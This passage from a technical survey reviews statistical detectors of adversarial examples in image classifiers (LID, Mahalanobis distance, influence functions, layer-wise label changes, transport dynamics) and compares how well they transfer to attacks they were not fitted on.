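Suppose an input has four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. If each distance is divided by the largest, the logarithms of the results average −0.59, so the estimate is 1.7. For distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.080 and the estimate is 12.5. A high estimate means the neighbours lie at nearly the same distance, as points in a high-dimensional space tend to do.

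Ma and colleagues give two reasons to expect adversarial examples to have high local intrinsic dimensionality. First, an attack may change every pixel, so it can move the image in far more directions than those in which natural images vary. Second, the altered image's neighbours are likely to come from more than one class, and together they span more dimensions than any one class does.

The detector estimates local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at each stage of the network by comparing the input's activations with the nearest 20 or 30 from a random batch of 100 clean training images. A logistic regression then combines the estimates. Ma and colleagues counted 26 stages in their 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, including the input, pooling and softmax, so each image yields 26 estimates. LID began to separate adversarial images from the others at the fully connected layers and separated them best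 at the softmax output.

On CIFAR-10, the LID detector reached an AUROC of 0.989 for CW and 0.824 for FGSM when it was fitted and tested on the same attack. A detector combining density and uncertainty scored 0.938 and 0.704 in the same tests. LID also did better on the other attacks and on MNIST and SVHN.

Ma and colleagues also added LID to the CW objective so that the attack would look for examples with low LID. Against a detector that used only the layer before the softmax, this attack failed on 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and on every MNIST image. Aldahdooh and colleagues nevertheless list LID among the detectors that later attacks circumvented. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found LID ineffective at detecting adversarial examples made on a different network.

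### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replace the neighbours with a summary of each class. They compute the average activation vector μ_c of every class c and one covariance matrix Σ, which records how activations vary around the class averages. The score is

M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

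This score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance from the input's activations f(x) to the closest class average, so a lower score is more suspicious. Unlike ordinary distance, Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much the activations of clean images vary in each direction. Suppose a layer has two units that vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input that differs from the class average by 2 in only the first unit has a squared distance of (2/2)² = 1, while the same difference in only the second gives (2/0.5)² = 16.

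The formula follows from treating each class as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of points, with the same covariance for all classes. Under that assumption, the probability of each class given the activations has exactly the form of a softmax classifier. This does not guarantee that a trained network's activations form such clouds. Lee and colleagues gave evidence that the approximation is reasonable by labelling test images by the nearest class average in Mahalanobis distance, which was about as accurate as the softmax layer.

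The full detector has two more steps. Before scoring, it nudges the image in the direction that raises the score:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ M(x))

The step has the same form as FGSM, but it moves the image toward a class instead of away from one. This can widen the difference between normal and abnormal inputs. When Lee and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 network to detect images of house numbers, which it had never seen in training, the step raised the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.983.

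The detector also computes a score Mₗ at several layers, averaging each feature map over all positions, and combines the scores in a weighted sum, Σₗ αₗMₗ. Logistic regression sets the weights αₗ. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, the detector fitted and tested on the same attack had an AUROC of 0.999 for FGSM, 0.916 for DeepFool and 0.958 for CW. LID scored 0.997, 0.885 and 0.822.

### Nearest neighbours and influence functions

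A network's label for an image depends more on some training images than on others. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test image would change if one training image z counted slightly more in training:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The two gradients show how the loss L on each image changes with the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Training images that would lower the loss on the test image are helpful, and those that would raise it are harmful.

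Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, observed that the most helpful training images for a clean input are usually also among its nearest neighbours in activation space, while for an adversarial input the two sets tend to lie apart. Their detector, NNIF, finds the M most helpful and M most harmful training images for an input and records each one's distance from the input in activation space and its rank among all the neighbours. Logistic regression then uses these distances and ranks to classify the input as clean or adversarial.

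The distances to the helpful images contribute most to detection. For DeepFool on CIFAR-10, these distances alone gave an AUROC of 0.998, and adding the other measurements barely changed it. The distances to the harmful images alone gave 0.821, and their ranks alone gave 0.661. Harmful images usually belong to a different class from the one predicted, so they rank far down the list of neighbours whether or not the input is adversarial.

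NNIF takes a lot of computation because every new input requires an influence score for each training image. Cohen and colleagues scored a random 10,000 of the 49,000 training images for each test image so that they could finish their tests. They also tested NNIF against a version of the CW attack that kept the attacked image close to the original's helpful training images. This attack lowered NNIF's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 92.0% to 90.8%. The attacker knew the method but not the trained detector's parameters, and targeted only the last hidden layer.

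The table gives the AUROC that Cohen and colleagues measured with a 34-layer ResNet, with each detector fitted and tested on the same attack.

| Data set and detector | FGSM | DeepFool | CW | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LID | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | 0.998 | 0.975 | 0.965 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10, NNIF | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100, LID | 0.923 | 0.516 | 0.678 | 0.737 |
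| CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | 0.999 | 0.621 | 0.744 | 0.785 |
| CIFAR-100, NNIF | 1.000 | 0.772 | 0.965 | 0.966 |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, with a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10. Every detector did worse against DeepFool on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and LID was close to chance even though it had been trained on DeepFool examples.

Scores on seen attacks also vary between papers, even when the method, data set and name of the attack match. For the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-100, Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.853 against DeepFool and 0.918 against CW, also with a ResNet, while Cohen and colleagues measured 0.621 and 0.744. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues got the higher score for DeepFool. Differences in the trained networks or in the attacks' settings could explain this.

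### Where the adversarial examples come in

Kernel density, LID, the Mahalanobis distance and the NNIF measurements can all be computed for a new input without any adversarial examples. But the usual experiments need such examples to train the final classifier, and often to choose the settings too.

| Method | Taken from clean training images | Fitted or tuned with adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
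| Kernel density | Activations of each class | Weights for density and uncertainty, and sometimes the bandwidth σ |
| LID | Neighbours in a batch of 100 images | A weight for each layer, and the number of neighbours k |
| Mahalanobis | Class averages and shared covariance | A weight for each layer, and the size ε of the nudge |
| NNIF | Helpful and harmful images and their activations | Weights for ranks and distances, and the number of images M |

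Feinman and colleagues criticise the detector network of Metzen and colleagues for needing adversarial examples to train on, since nobody knows how well a few attacks represent all possible ones. They describe their own method as oblivious to the attack algorithm. This is true of a detector that only thresholds the density, but to train their combined detector, they attacked every correctly classified training image with FGSM, BIM, JSMA and CW.

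Ma and colleagues fitted their logistic regression on adversarial, clean and noisy versions of the same images. They chose the k used to estimate LID, and the bandwidth for the kernel density they compared with LID, by average AUROC over all the attacks in the study. They present the result as a baseline for studying LID and leave robust detection to later work. Lee and colleagues set aside 10% of the test images to fit the weights and tune the other settings. Cohen and colleagues took 1,000 validation images, excluded those the network misclassified, and used the rest along with an attacked copy of each.

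Deep k-Nearest Neighbors estimates how trustworthy a network's label is by checking whether the labels of neighbouring images match it. The method was not originally a supervised detector, but Cohen and colleagues turned it into one to compare it with NNIF, by training a logistic regression on its outputs for clean and attacked images.

The fitted step matters because the best weights depend on the attack. On CIFAR-10, Feinman and colleagues found that uncertainty rose for 92.9% of CW examples, but rarely for BIM examples when the attack kept running after crossing the decision boundary. A classifier fitted on CW would learn to treat high uncertainty as suspicious, which is the wrong signal for that version of BIM. Layer weights can also be specific to an attack. On unseen attacks, these detectors' scores range from almost unchanged to far below chance.

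Aldahdooh and colleagues therefore class all four methods as supervised. Each also has a simpler form that is nearly clean-only. For example, a designer could use the Mahalanobis score of one layer and set the threshold on clean images. Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest using a threshold on the distance to the helpful images for NNIF, partly because an attacker who obtained the weights of a logistic regression could exploit them.

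### Label changes from layer to layer

In *Detecting adversarial example attacks to deep neural networks*, Carrara, Falchi and colleagues (2017) checked whether an input's nearest neighbours in activation space belonged to its predicted class. Using only the last pooling layer of an ImageNet classifier, they found the 1,000 training images with the closest activations and calculated the share in that class. If the network predicts "dog" but only 20 of the 1,000 neighbours are dogs, the score is 0.02 and the prediction is suspect. They reasoned that an attack targets the final label, so an attacked image may still resemble its true class in a hidden layer. Computing the score requires only the network and its clean training images.

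Katzir and Elovici (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, extend this to every layer. An adversarial image should lie near its true class in the early layers, because it still looks like the original, but it must lie near the wrong class by the last layers. The class of its neighbours has to change somewhere in between, and it may change later than it would for a clean image.

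The detector is built in four steps:

1. Run clean images through the network and reduce each layer's activations to at most 100 numbers by principal component analysis (PCA).
2. At each layer, label an image by a vote among its five nearest neighbours. This gives a sequence of labels, such as cat, dog, dog, dog.
3. For each pair of successive layers, calculate Pᵢ, the share of clean images whose label changes between them.
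4. Score a new image by adding ln Pᵢ for every step where its label changes and ln(1 − Pᵢ) for every step where it stays the same.

The total is the log-likelihood of the image's pattern of changes, if changes at different steps are independent. A low value means clean images rarely show this pattern. The score depends on where the label changes, but not on which classes are involved.

Suppose the change probabilities at four successive steps are 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01. They fall because the network separates the classes better with depth. An image whose label changes only at the first step scores

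ln 0.5 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.95 + ln 0.99 ≈ −0.98

If the label changes at both the first and the last step, the final term becomes ln 0.01 and the total is about −5.6. The extra change lowers the score so much because only one clean image in 100 changes label at the last step. If that probability were 0.5, as it is at the first step, the extra change would not affect the score, because changing and staying would be equally likely.

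Katzir and Elovici tested the detector on a six-layer MNIST network and a CIFAR-10 version of VGG16 in which they counted 34 layers. For MNIST, they used half of the 10,000 test images to model clean behaviour and attacked the other half with CW, choosing a random wrong class as the target for each image. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a stronger attack setting. Every attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images kept changing label through most of the network, while clean images changed label less often in deeper layers.

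The AUROC was 0.91 on MNIST and 0.92 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, clean images that the network had misclassified made up 6.3% of all images but 30% to 40% of the false alarms, depending on the threshold. Their labels changed often, including in the last ten layers, much like those of adversarial images. When Katzir and Elovici counted only correctly classified images, the AUROC rose to 0.95. An operator can't exclude misclassified images, because that requires knowing the true labels. But an alarm on a misclassified image may still be useful if the aim is to catch wrong labels of any kind.

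The published algorithm calculates the change probabilities on the same images that it stores as possible neighbours. Each of these images is therefore its own nearest neighbour and casts one of the five votes for its true class at every layer. New clean images don't have this guaranteed vote, so their labels may change more often than the probabilities suggest.

Katzir and Elovici found a correlation of only 0.009 between the detector's score and the size of the perturbation. They took this as a sign that the detector picks up something inherent in adversarial examples, which made them more confident that it would work on future attacks. But they measured the correlation on examples from one attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so it does not show how the detector would respond to PGD at several perturbation budgets.

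Katzir and Elovici tested only the CW attack, so they never measured the expected resistance to future attacks. They computed the change probabilities from clean images alone, but used CW examples when choosing the cutoff. Because the number of PCA components affected accuracy, they settled on 100 by trial and error. They also expected the nearest-neighbour vote to block simple gradient attacks on the detector, since the vote has no gradient, but did not test this against an attacker who knew about the detector.

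### Training the network to keep clusters apart

All of these methods leave the classifier unchanged. If adversarial and clean activations overlap in a layer, no measure of distance in that layer can fully separate them. Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, looked for such overlap on MNIST. They trained a network to place each digit class around its own centre in the output space, then attacked it with PGD at ε = 0.3. The adversarial examples misclassified as a given digit formed a cluster, even though they came from images of many different digits, and that cluster overlapped with the clean images of the given digit.

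The attack in this experiment directly minimised the distance to the wrong class's centre, so the overlap shows where an attacker who targets distance can place an image. Ordinary attacks may produce less overlap. Joe and colleagues report similar overlaps in an ordinary classifier and in networks used with other detectors, including LID.

They therefore train the classifier itself to send adversarial examples to a separate cluster centred on the origin. Each class y has a fixed centre μ_y, a vector with the value M in its own block of l entries and zero everywhere else. Any two class centres are M√(2l) apart, and each is M√l from the origin.

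Training alternates between attacking the network and updating it. The attack uses L-infinity PGD to move an image towards the nearest wrong centre, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. If the attacked image lands close enough to a wrong centre to pass as clean, it is labelled "adversarial" and the update pulls it towards the origin. If the attack fails, the image keeps its original label and the update pulls it towards its own class centre, as it does with clean images. Successful attacks become rare as training goes on, so Joe and colleagues average the loss over them separately to keep the other images from dominating the total loss.

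The trained network labels an input by its nearest class centre and flags it if the distance exceeds a threshold for that class. Each threshold is the distance that 1% of the class's clean images exceed. The adversarial cluster is used only during training, to keep attacked images away from the class centres.

The design resembles the classifier that Carlini and Wagner broke, which was retrained with an extra class for adversarial examples, but it uses absolute distance. A softmax classifier only compares classes with one another, so it can be confident about an input that is far from all of them if one is closer than the rest, whereas a distance threshold rejects that input.

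Joe and colleagues tested seven attacks, including detector-aware ones, with perturbations measured in the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. They scored each detector by the share of images for which an attack fooled the classifier and escaped detection. In the worst case across these attacks, their method improved on existing detectors by up to 45% on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10. The method is supervised, because the whole network is trained with PGD examples, and using it requires retraining the classifier.

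Another method, described by Aldahdooh and colleagues, reshapes the clusters without any adversarial examples. It retrains the classifier on clean images with a different loss, reverse cross-entropy, which is intended to make clean and adversarial activations easier to tell apart. It then estimates a kernel density for each class and flags inputs whose density falls below a threshold.

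## What happens when the attack method changes

In 2017, Metzen and colleagues tested detector networks attached to VGG16, using photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They trained a separate detector on each of five attacks and tested every detector on all five. The table gives the accuracy on a balanced test set.

| Trained on | FGSM | BIM (L-infinity) | BIM (L2) | DeepFool (L2) | DeepFool (L-infinity) |
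|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| BIM (L-infinity) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| BIM (L2) | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| DeepFool (L2) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepFool (L-infinity) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The detector trained on FGSM scored 0.89 on FGSM but only 0.61 on the L2 version of DeepFool. The detector trained on L2 DeepFool scored between 0.81 and 0.88 on all five attacks. How well a detector transfers between two attacks can therefore depend on which one it was trained on.

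The accuracy of 0.61 also understates how many attacks the detector missed. The clean half of the test set is the same 500 images for every attack, so the detector's false positive rate (FPR) stays fixed and only its true positive rate (TPR) changes. On a balanced test set, the accuracy of 0.89 on FGSM examples means that the TPR exceeds the FPR by 0.78, so the FPR is at most 0.22. At an accuracy of 0.61, the TPR exceeds the FPR by only 0.22. The FGSM detector therefore caught at least 78% of the FGSM examples but only 22% to 44% of the L2 DeepFool examples.

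Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since each score is based on 500 images and their attacked copies. The attacks differed in size as well as method. The L-infinity version of BIM could change each pixel value by up to 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, while DeepFool could change it by up to 6. The L2 version of BIM had a budget of 800.

### Does transfer run from stronger to weaker attacks?

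Metzen and colleagues concluded that detectors transfer best between similar attacks, and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. They call an attack strong if it fools the classifier on most images and is hard to detect. On CIFAR-10 they ranked FGSM as weak, DeepFool as relatively strong and BIM in between, with the L2 version of an attack usually slightly stronger than the L-infinity version.

The two DeepFool rows of the ImageNet table fit this rule, but the row for L2 BIM does not. That detector scored only 0.63 on FGSM and 0.61 on L-infinity BIM, which should both be weaker attacks, and 0.78 on L2 DeepFool, which should be a stronger one. Sharing a norm seems to have mattered more than attack strength.

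Their CIFAR-10 results contradict the rule more directly. Detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly on the other attacks, while detectors trained on BIM did fairly well on DeepFool. The results for BIM and FGSM did fit the rule, since detectors trained on BIM worked well on FGSM but not the other way round.

Detector placement may explain part of this. On CIFAR-10, the DeepFool detectors sat near the output, where FGSM was harder to detect than at a middle layer. On ImageNet, all five detectors used the same layer. An attack's strength is at best a rough guide to how well a detector trained on it will transfer, so a designer who trains only on the strongest available attack can't count on catching weaker ones.

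### An unseen attack or a harder one

A detector can do worse on a new attack for two reasons. It may never have seen the attack, or the attack may be hard to detect even for a detector trained on it. Telling these apart takes a third score. Write S(A, B) for the score of a detector fitted on attack A and tested on attack B. Then

S(A, A) − S(A, B) = [S(A, A) − S(B, B)] + [S(B, B) − S(A, B)]

The difference S(A, A) − S(B, B) measures how much harder B is to detect than A when each detector is trained on the attack it is tested on. The transfer gap, S(B, B) − S(A, B), measures how much worse a detector does on B when it is trained on A instead of B.

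On ImageNet, the detector trained on FGSM scored 0.28 lower on L2 DeepFool than on FGSM. Of that drop, 0.04 arose because L2 DeepFool is slightly harder to detect, even for a detector trained on it, and 0.24 because the FGSM detector had not seen L2 DeepFool in training. The drop from meeting an unseen attack was at most 0.08 for the detector trained on L2 DeepFool, but reached 0.26 for the one trained on L2 BIM.

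The split is approximate because S(B, B) is one particular detector's score rather than the best achievable score. The drop attributed to transfer can therefore be negative. For example, the detector trained on L-infinity DeepFool scored 0.89 on L-infinity BIM, while the detector trained on L-infinity BIM itself scored 0.87.

### Attackers who don't know about the detector

Carlini and Wagner also tested several detectors in 2017 against attackers who didn't know a detector was in use. They replaced the simple attacks in the original papers with their own CW attack. In some tests they refitted the detector to the new attack, so those results show how it performs on a harder attack rather than an unseen one.

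| Detector | Fitted on CW examples? | Result on CW |
|---|---|---|
| Detector network of Metzen and colleagues | Almost certainly | CIFAR-10: TPR 81%, FPR 28% |
| First stage of Li and Li's cascade | Yes | MNIST: TPR 62%, FPR 37%; CIFAR-10: TPR 56%, FPR 40% |
| Classifier retrained with an extra class | Yes | MNIST: TPR 98.5%; CIFAR-10: TPR 70%, FPR 40% |
| Kernel density with a threshold | No | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 |
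| Dropout uncertainty with a threshold | No | MNIST: TPR 75%; CIFAR-10: TPR 95% |

The detector network had caught 99% of examples from FGSM and JSMA. Carlini and Wagner found it hard to train and tried several optimisers, settings and starting points. Their best version caught 81% of CW examples, with a false-positive rate of 28%. At those rates, if one input in a thousand were adversarial, only about 0.3% of its alarms would be correct. They write that they trained it in the same way as another detector, which they had fitted on CW examples, so it had very probably seen CW too. The fall from 99% is therefore mainly evidence that CW is harder to detect than FGSM or JSMA, and only weak evidence about how the detector performs on unseen attacks.

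Li and Li's cascade is a clearer case, because Carlini and Wagner state that they trained it on CW examples. In the original ImageNet tests, its first stage caught 80% of adversarial images with no false positives. In the new tests, it flagged 56% of adversarial images and 40% of clean ones, so it distinguished them poorly even though it was trained on the same attack. The new tests also used a different data set, so CW alone may not account for the whole drop.

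Carlini and Wagner report false positive rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10 for the full cascade. These figures depend on how the stages are combined. They describe a cascade that rejects an image if any stage rejects it, so each stage adds false alarms. In Li and Li's design, each stage removes some. The first-stage results don't depend on how the stages are combined.

CW was an unseen attack only for the two threshold detectors. On MNIST, dropout uncertainty detected 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples with an FPR below 1%, but only 75% of CW examples. On CIFAR-10, it detected 95% of CW examples, so an unseen attack is not always harder to detect.

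Kernel density failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of CW examples had a higher, not lower, density than the images they came from. Feinman and colleagues had found a lower density for 92.4% of CW examples on the same data set. CW examples therefore do not consistently have a lower density than the original images. Differences in the network, the bandwidth or the attack's settings could explain why the two results disagree.

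Aldahdooh and colleagues also found that detectors can miss many examples from an attack they were fitted to. They fitted detectors separately to each of 19 attacks on MNIST, counting different budgets as different attacks, and tested them on the same attack. LID detected 76% of successful attacks on average, with an FPR of 1.2%. Its TPR ranged from 57% for one version of PGD to almost 100% for a high-confidence version of CW. The detector that combines kernel density with dropout uncertainty detected 53% on average, and almost none of the examples from one version of PGD. A low score on an unseen attack is therefore hard to interpret without the detector's score when fitted to that attack.

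### Detectors fitted on FGSM

FGSM takes only one step, so generating training examples with it takes little compute. Cohen and colleagues fitted several detectors on FGSM and tested them on five other attacks, including the elastic-net attack (EAD), which is related to CW but also penalises the L1 size of the change. They also fitted each detector on each of the other attacks, which provides a baseline for measuring how much performance the FGSM-fitted detectors lose on those attacks.

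When the detectors used only the last hidden layer, LID's AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.807 on FGSM to 0.523 on DeepFool. LID also scored 0.523 when it was fitted on DeepFool itself, so the whole drop came from DeepFool being harder to detect in that layer, not from a failure to transfer.

The two scores match because the detector had almost nothing to fit. With one layer, LID produces a single number per image. Logistic regression can rescale that number, which may reverse the order of the images but can't otherwise change it, and AUROC depends only on the order. The other setting was the number of neighbours, and on CIFAR-100 tuning chose 10 for every attack.

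With Mahalanobis on CIFAR-10, by contrast, tuning a single setting for one attack can reduce performance on another. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.968 on FGSM to 0.689 on EAD, but it reached 0.853 on EAD when fitted on that attack. The greater difficulty of detecting EAD therefore accounts for 0.115 of the drop, and poor transfer from FGSM accounts for 0.164. This detector also produces one number per image when it uses one layer, so the weights can't explain the transfer loss. The remaining explanation is the size of the perturbation it adds to each image before scoring, which was tuned to 0.0002 for FGSM and 0.00001 for EAD. For JSMA, the tuned size was the same as for FGSM, and the AUROC on JSMA was identical whether the detector was fitted on FGSM or JSMA.

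With more layers, logistic regression has more weights to fit, and the drop in performance on unseen attacks can be much larger. The next table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10 of NNIF, the detector that uses influence functions and nearest neighbours.

| Tested on | Last layer, fitted on FGSM | Last layer, fitted on the tested attack | All layers, fitted on FGSM | All layers, fitted on the tested attack |
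|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.878 | 0.878 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| JSMA | 0.948 | 0.977 | 0.928 | 0.995 |
| DeepFool | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.798 | 0.993 |
| CW | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.844 | 0.995 |
| PGD | 0.939 | 0.940 | 0.817 | 0.983 |
| EAD | 0.870 | 0.881 | 0.700 | 0.951 |

Using only the last layer, NNIF detected four of the five unseen attacks better than it detected FGSM. Using all the layers made it almost perfect on FGSM, raising its AUROC from 0.878 to 1.000, but worse on every unseen attack. A designer with only FGSM examples would therefore choose the version that transferred worse.

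The results on CIFAR-100 were less uniform. Using all the layers improved NNIF's transfer from FGSM to JSMA and PGD but worsened it for DeepFool, CW and EAD. Mahalanobis, using all the layers and fitted on FGSM, scored 0.999 on FGSM but between 0.52 and 0.54 on DeepFool, CW, PGD and EAD. When it was fitted and tested on the same attack, it scored between 0.62 and 0.79 on those four. They were therefore hard to detect even when seen, and fitting on FGSM instead removed most of the remaining signal.

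### Seen-attack accuracy against transfer

A similar trade-off appears in a detector built from autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input to a short code and then try to rebuild the input from it. In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020) train a separate autoencoder for each of several layers, using only clean activations. A support vector machine then classifies the combined codes as normal or adversarial. The support vector machine is trained on adversarial examples, so the detector is supervised.

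Wójcik and colleagues compared it with Mahalanobis on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, using a ResNet and a DenseNet for each. They counted only attacks that fooled the classifier, and included noisy images in the normal group. The table gives the average AUROC over the six combinations of data set and network.

| Detector and fitting | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, fitted on the tested attack | 0.986 | 0.881 | 0.919 |
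| Mahalanobis, fitted on FGSM | 0.979 | 0.808 | 0.904 |
| Autoencoders, fitted on the tested attack | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 |
| Autoencoders, fitted on FGSM | 0.948 | 0.792 | 0.914 |

The autoencoder detector had a better average than the Mahalanobis detector on BIM, DeepFool and CW when it was fitted on those attacks. When it was fitted on FGSM instead, its average was worse on BIM and DeepFool and only slightly better on CW. Wójcik and colleagues suggest there might be a trade-off between accuracy on the attack a detector was fitted on and transfer to other attacks. Their averages are consistent with this, but two detectors are too few to establish it.

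The largest losses in AUROC were on SVHN with the ResNet. Both detectors had an AUROC above 0.95 on DeepFool when fitted on it, but when they were fitted on FGSM, Mahalanobis scored 0.722 and the autoencoders 0.757. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from fitting the detectors on a different attack.

The Mahalanobis scores also show why it is unsafe to compare transfer across papers. Cohen and colleagues and Wójcik and colleagues both fitted this detector on FGSM examples, using several layers of a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Cohen and colleagues got 0.863 on DeepFool and 0.852 on CW, while Wójcik and colleagues got 0.781 and 0.939. Each group trained its own network, and the test sets differed, so even the attack with the lower score is different in the two papers.

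### Scores below chance

LID did far worse in *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019), which tested it on a bag-of-words network. This type of network describes an image by how closely its parts match a set of stored prototypes. On MNIST, LID fitted on FGSM scored 0.912 on FGSM and 0.290 on CW. These are AUROCs, since the FGSM value matches one reported as an AUROC elsewhere in the paper.

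An AUROC this far below 0.5 means that LID's scores did help separate CW examples from clean images, but in the wrong direction, as clean images tended to get the more suspicious scores. Reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.710 on CW, slightly more than the 0.685 that LID reached when fitted on CW. But nobody would know to reverse them without some CW examples, and doing so would cut the AUROC on FGSM to 0.088.

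The figure also comes from few examples, because CW fooled this network on only 3.9% of MNIST images and the test included only successful attacks. On the other three data sets, LID stayed above chance on CW, but its performance still dropped considerably. The table gives its AUROC on CW. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Data set | Fitted on FGSM | Fitted on CW |
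|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.290 | 0.685 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.650 | 0.708 |
| SVHN | 0.752 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.661 | 0.932 |

Here the drop in detection performance on CIFAR-10 when the attack changed was 0.271. Cohen and colleagues found that on the same data set, LID's drop from FGSM to CW was zero when it used only the last layer and 0.06 when it used all layers. How well LID transfers therefore also depends on the network under attack and on the layers the detector uses.

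Nakka and Salzmann proposed a detector that takes the prototype the input activates most and checks whether a picture of that prototype looks like the input. An attacked image of a dog that activates a cat prototype should fail this check. They fitted the detector on a version of BIM that stops as soon as the label changes. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.954 on CW and 0.869 on FGSM, compared with 0.964 and almost 1.000 when fitted on those attacks. Fitting on BIM instead therefore lowered the score by 0.01 on CW and 0.13 on FGSM, even though FGSM is the weaker attack. This is another exception to the rule that detectors transfer from stronger attacks to weaker ones.

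These scores are somewhat inflated because, for each detector, Nakka and Salzmann report the results for the training attack that transferred best. Someone who had to choose a training attack in advance would sometimes choose a worse one.

### Following the activations from block to block

Each block of a ResNet adds a correction to the activations it receives. In *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023) treat the successive activations as the path of a point moving through space. Their method, like Katzir and Elovici's detector, is based on the idea that an attacked image has to cross from its true class to another somewhere along that path.

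Their transport detector records two numbers for each block:

‖r‖² / d and cos(r, 1)

Here r is the correction, d is its number of entries, and 1 is a vector of ones. The numbers measure the correction's size and its direction relative to a fixed line. A random forest uses these numbers to classify the input. For an image that passes through 16 blocks, the forest gets 32 numbers.

Karkar and colleagues fitted the detector on FGSM with ε = 0.03 and tested it on other attacks, including APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, and AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. They kept adversarial images that failed to fool the classifier. Each cell gives two accuracies on a balanced test set, in percent, first for a detector fitted on the tested attack and then for one fitted on FGSM.

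| Tested on | Transport, CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis, CIFAR-10 | Transport, CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 94.1 / 89.3 | 82.1 / 77.3 | 96.0 / 91.9 | 93.9 / 90.9 |
| BIM | 97.5 / 96.0 | 86.8 / 77.2 | 98.0 / 95.0 | 96.1 / 93.2 |
| AutoAttack | 88.9 / 85.1 | 80.5 / 72.1 | 84.9 / 73.3 | 83.9 / 73.1 |
| DeepFool | 100.0 / 91.0 | 91.5 / 80.1 | 99.8 / 85.2 | 97.3 / 82.7 |
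| CW | 98.0 / 93.2 | 85.6 / 79.9 | 97.0 / 78.2 | 95.4 / 76.4 |

The transport detector beat Mahalanobis on every unseen attack in the table. On CIFAR-10 it also lost less performance when the attack changed, an average of 4.8 percentage points compared with 7.9 for Mahalanobis. On CIFAR-100 the average losses were almost equal, at 10.4 and 10.1 points, so the transport detector's lead there came from its better performance before the attack changed.

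Two attacks that use only the classifier's outputs, HopSkipJump and the boundary attack, gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, the transport detector fitted on FGSM was 93.0% accurate on HopSkipJump and 90.9% on the boundary attack, down from 99.9% and 96.6%. Neither attack uses the classifier's gradient, so the detector must have learned something broader than the pattern of a single gradient step.

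A detector that used the pixels instead of the activations transferred much worse. It looks for departures from statistics that natural photographs tend to share. On CIFAR-10, it was 99.8% accurate on DeepFool when fitted on DeepFool and 51.4% when fitted on FGSM. Among other attacks, the version fitted on FGSM did well only on BIM and APGD, which are closely related to FGSM. Aldahdooh and colleagues saw the same pattern with a detector of this kind fitted on PGD. On MNIST, it detected every FGSM and BIM example, but only 2.5% of L-infinity CW examples and almost none from JSMA. Detectors that don't use activations can therefore also transfer poorly.

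Even a moderate loss of accuracy can make a detector much less useful. On CIFAR-100, the transport detector caught 99.9% of successful CW attacks at an FPR of 0.3% when fitted on CW. When fitted on FGSM, it caught 72.9% of them at an FPR of 3.7%. If one input in a thousand were adversarial, the share of alarms that were correct would fall from about 25% to about 2%.

Karkar and colleagues also retrained the classifier with a penalty on the size of the corrections, so that clean images would follow smoother and more similar paths. On the retrained CIFAR-10 network, the transport detector was still 99.8% accurate on DeepFool and 98.0% on CW when fitted on those attacks. When it was fitted on FGSM, retraining the classifier lowered its accuracy from 91.0% to 75.5% on DeepFool and from 93.2% to 75.2% on CW, but raised it from 96.0% to 98.8% on BIM. Retraining with reverse cross-entropy, another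 loss meant to make attacks easier to detect, was worse for transfer, with 99.9% accuracy on DeepFool when fitted on that attack and 63.4% when fitted on FGSM. The penalty improved the Mahalanobis detector's accuracy on unseen CIFAR-10 attacks by up to about ten points, so the same change to the classifier can help one detector transfer and hurt another.

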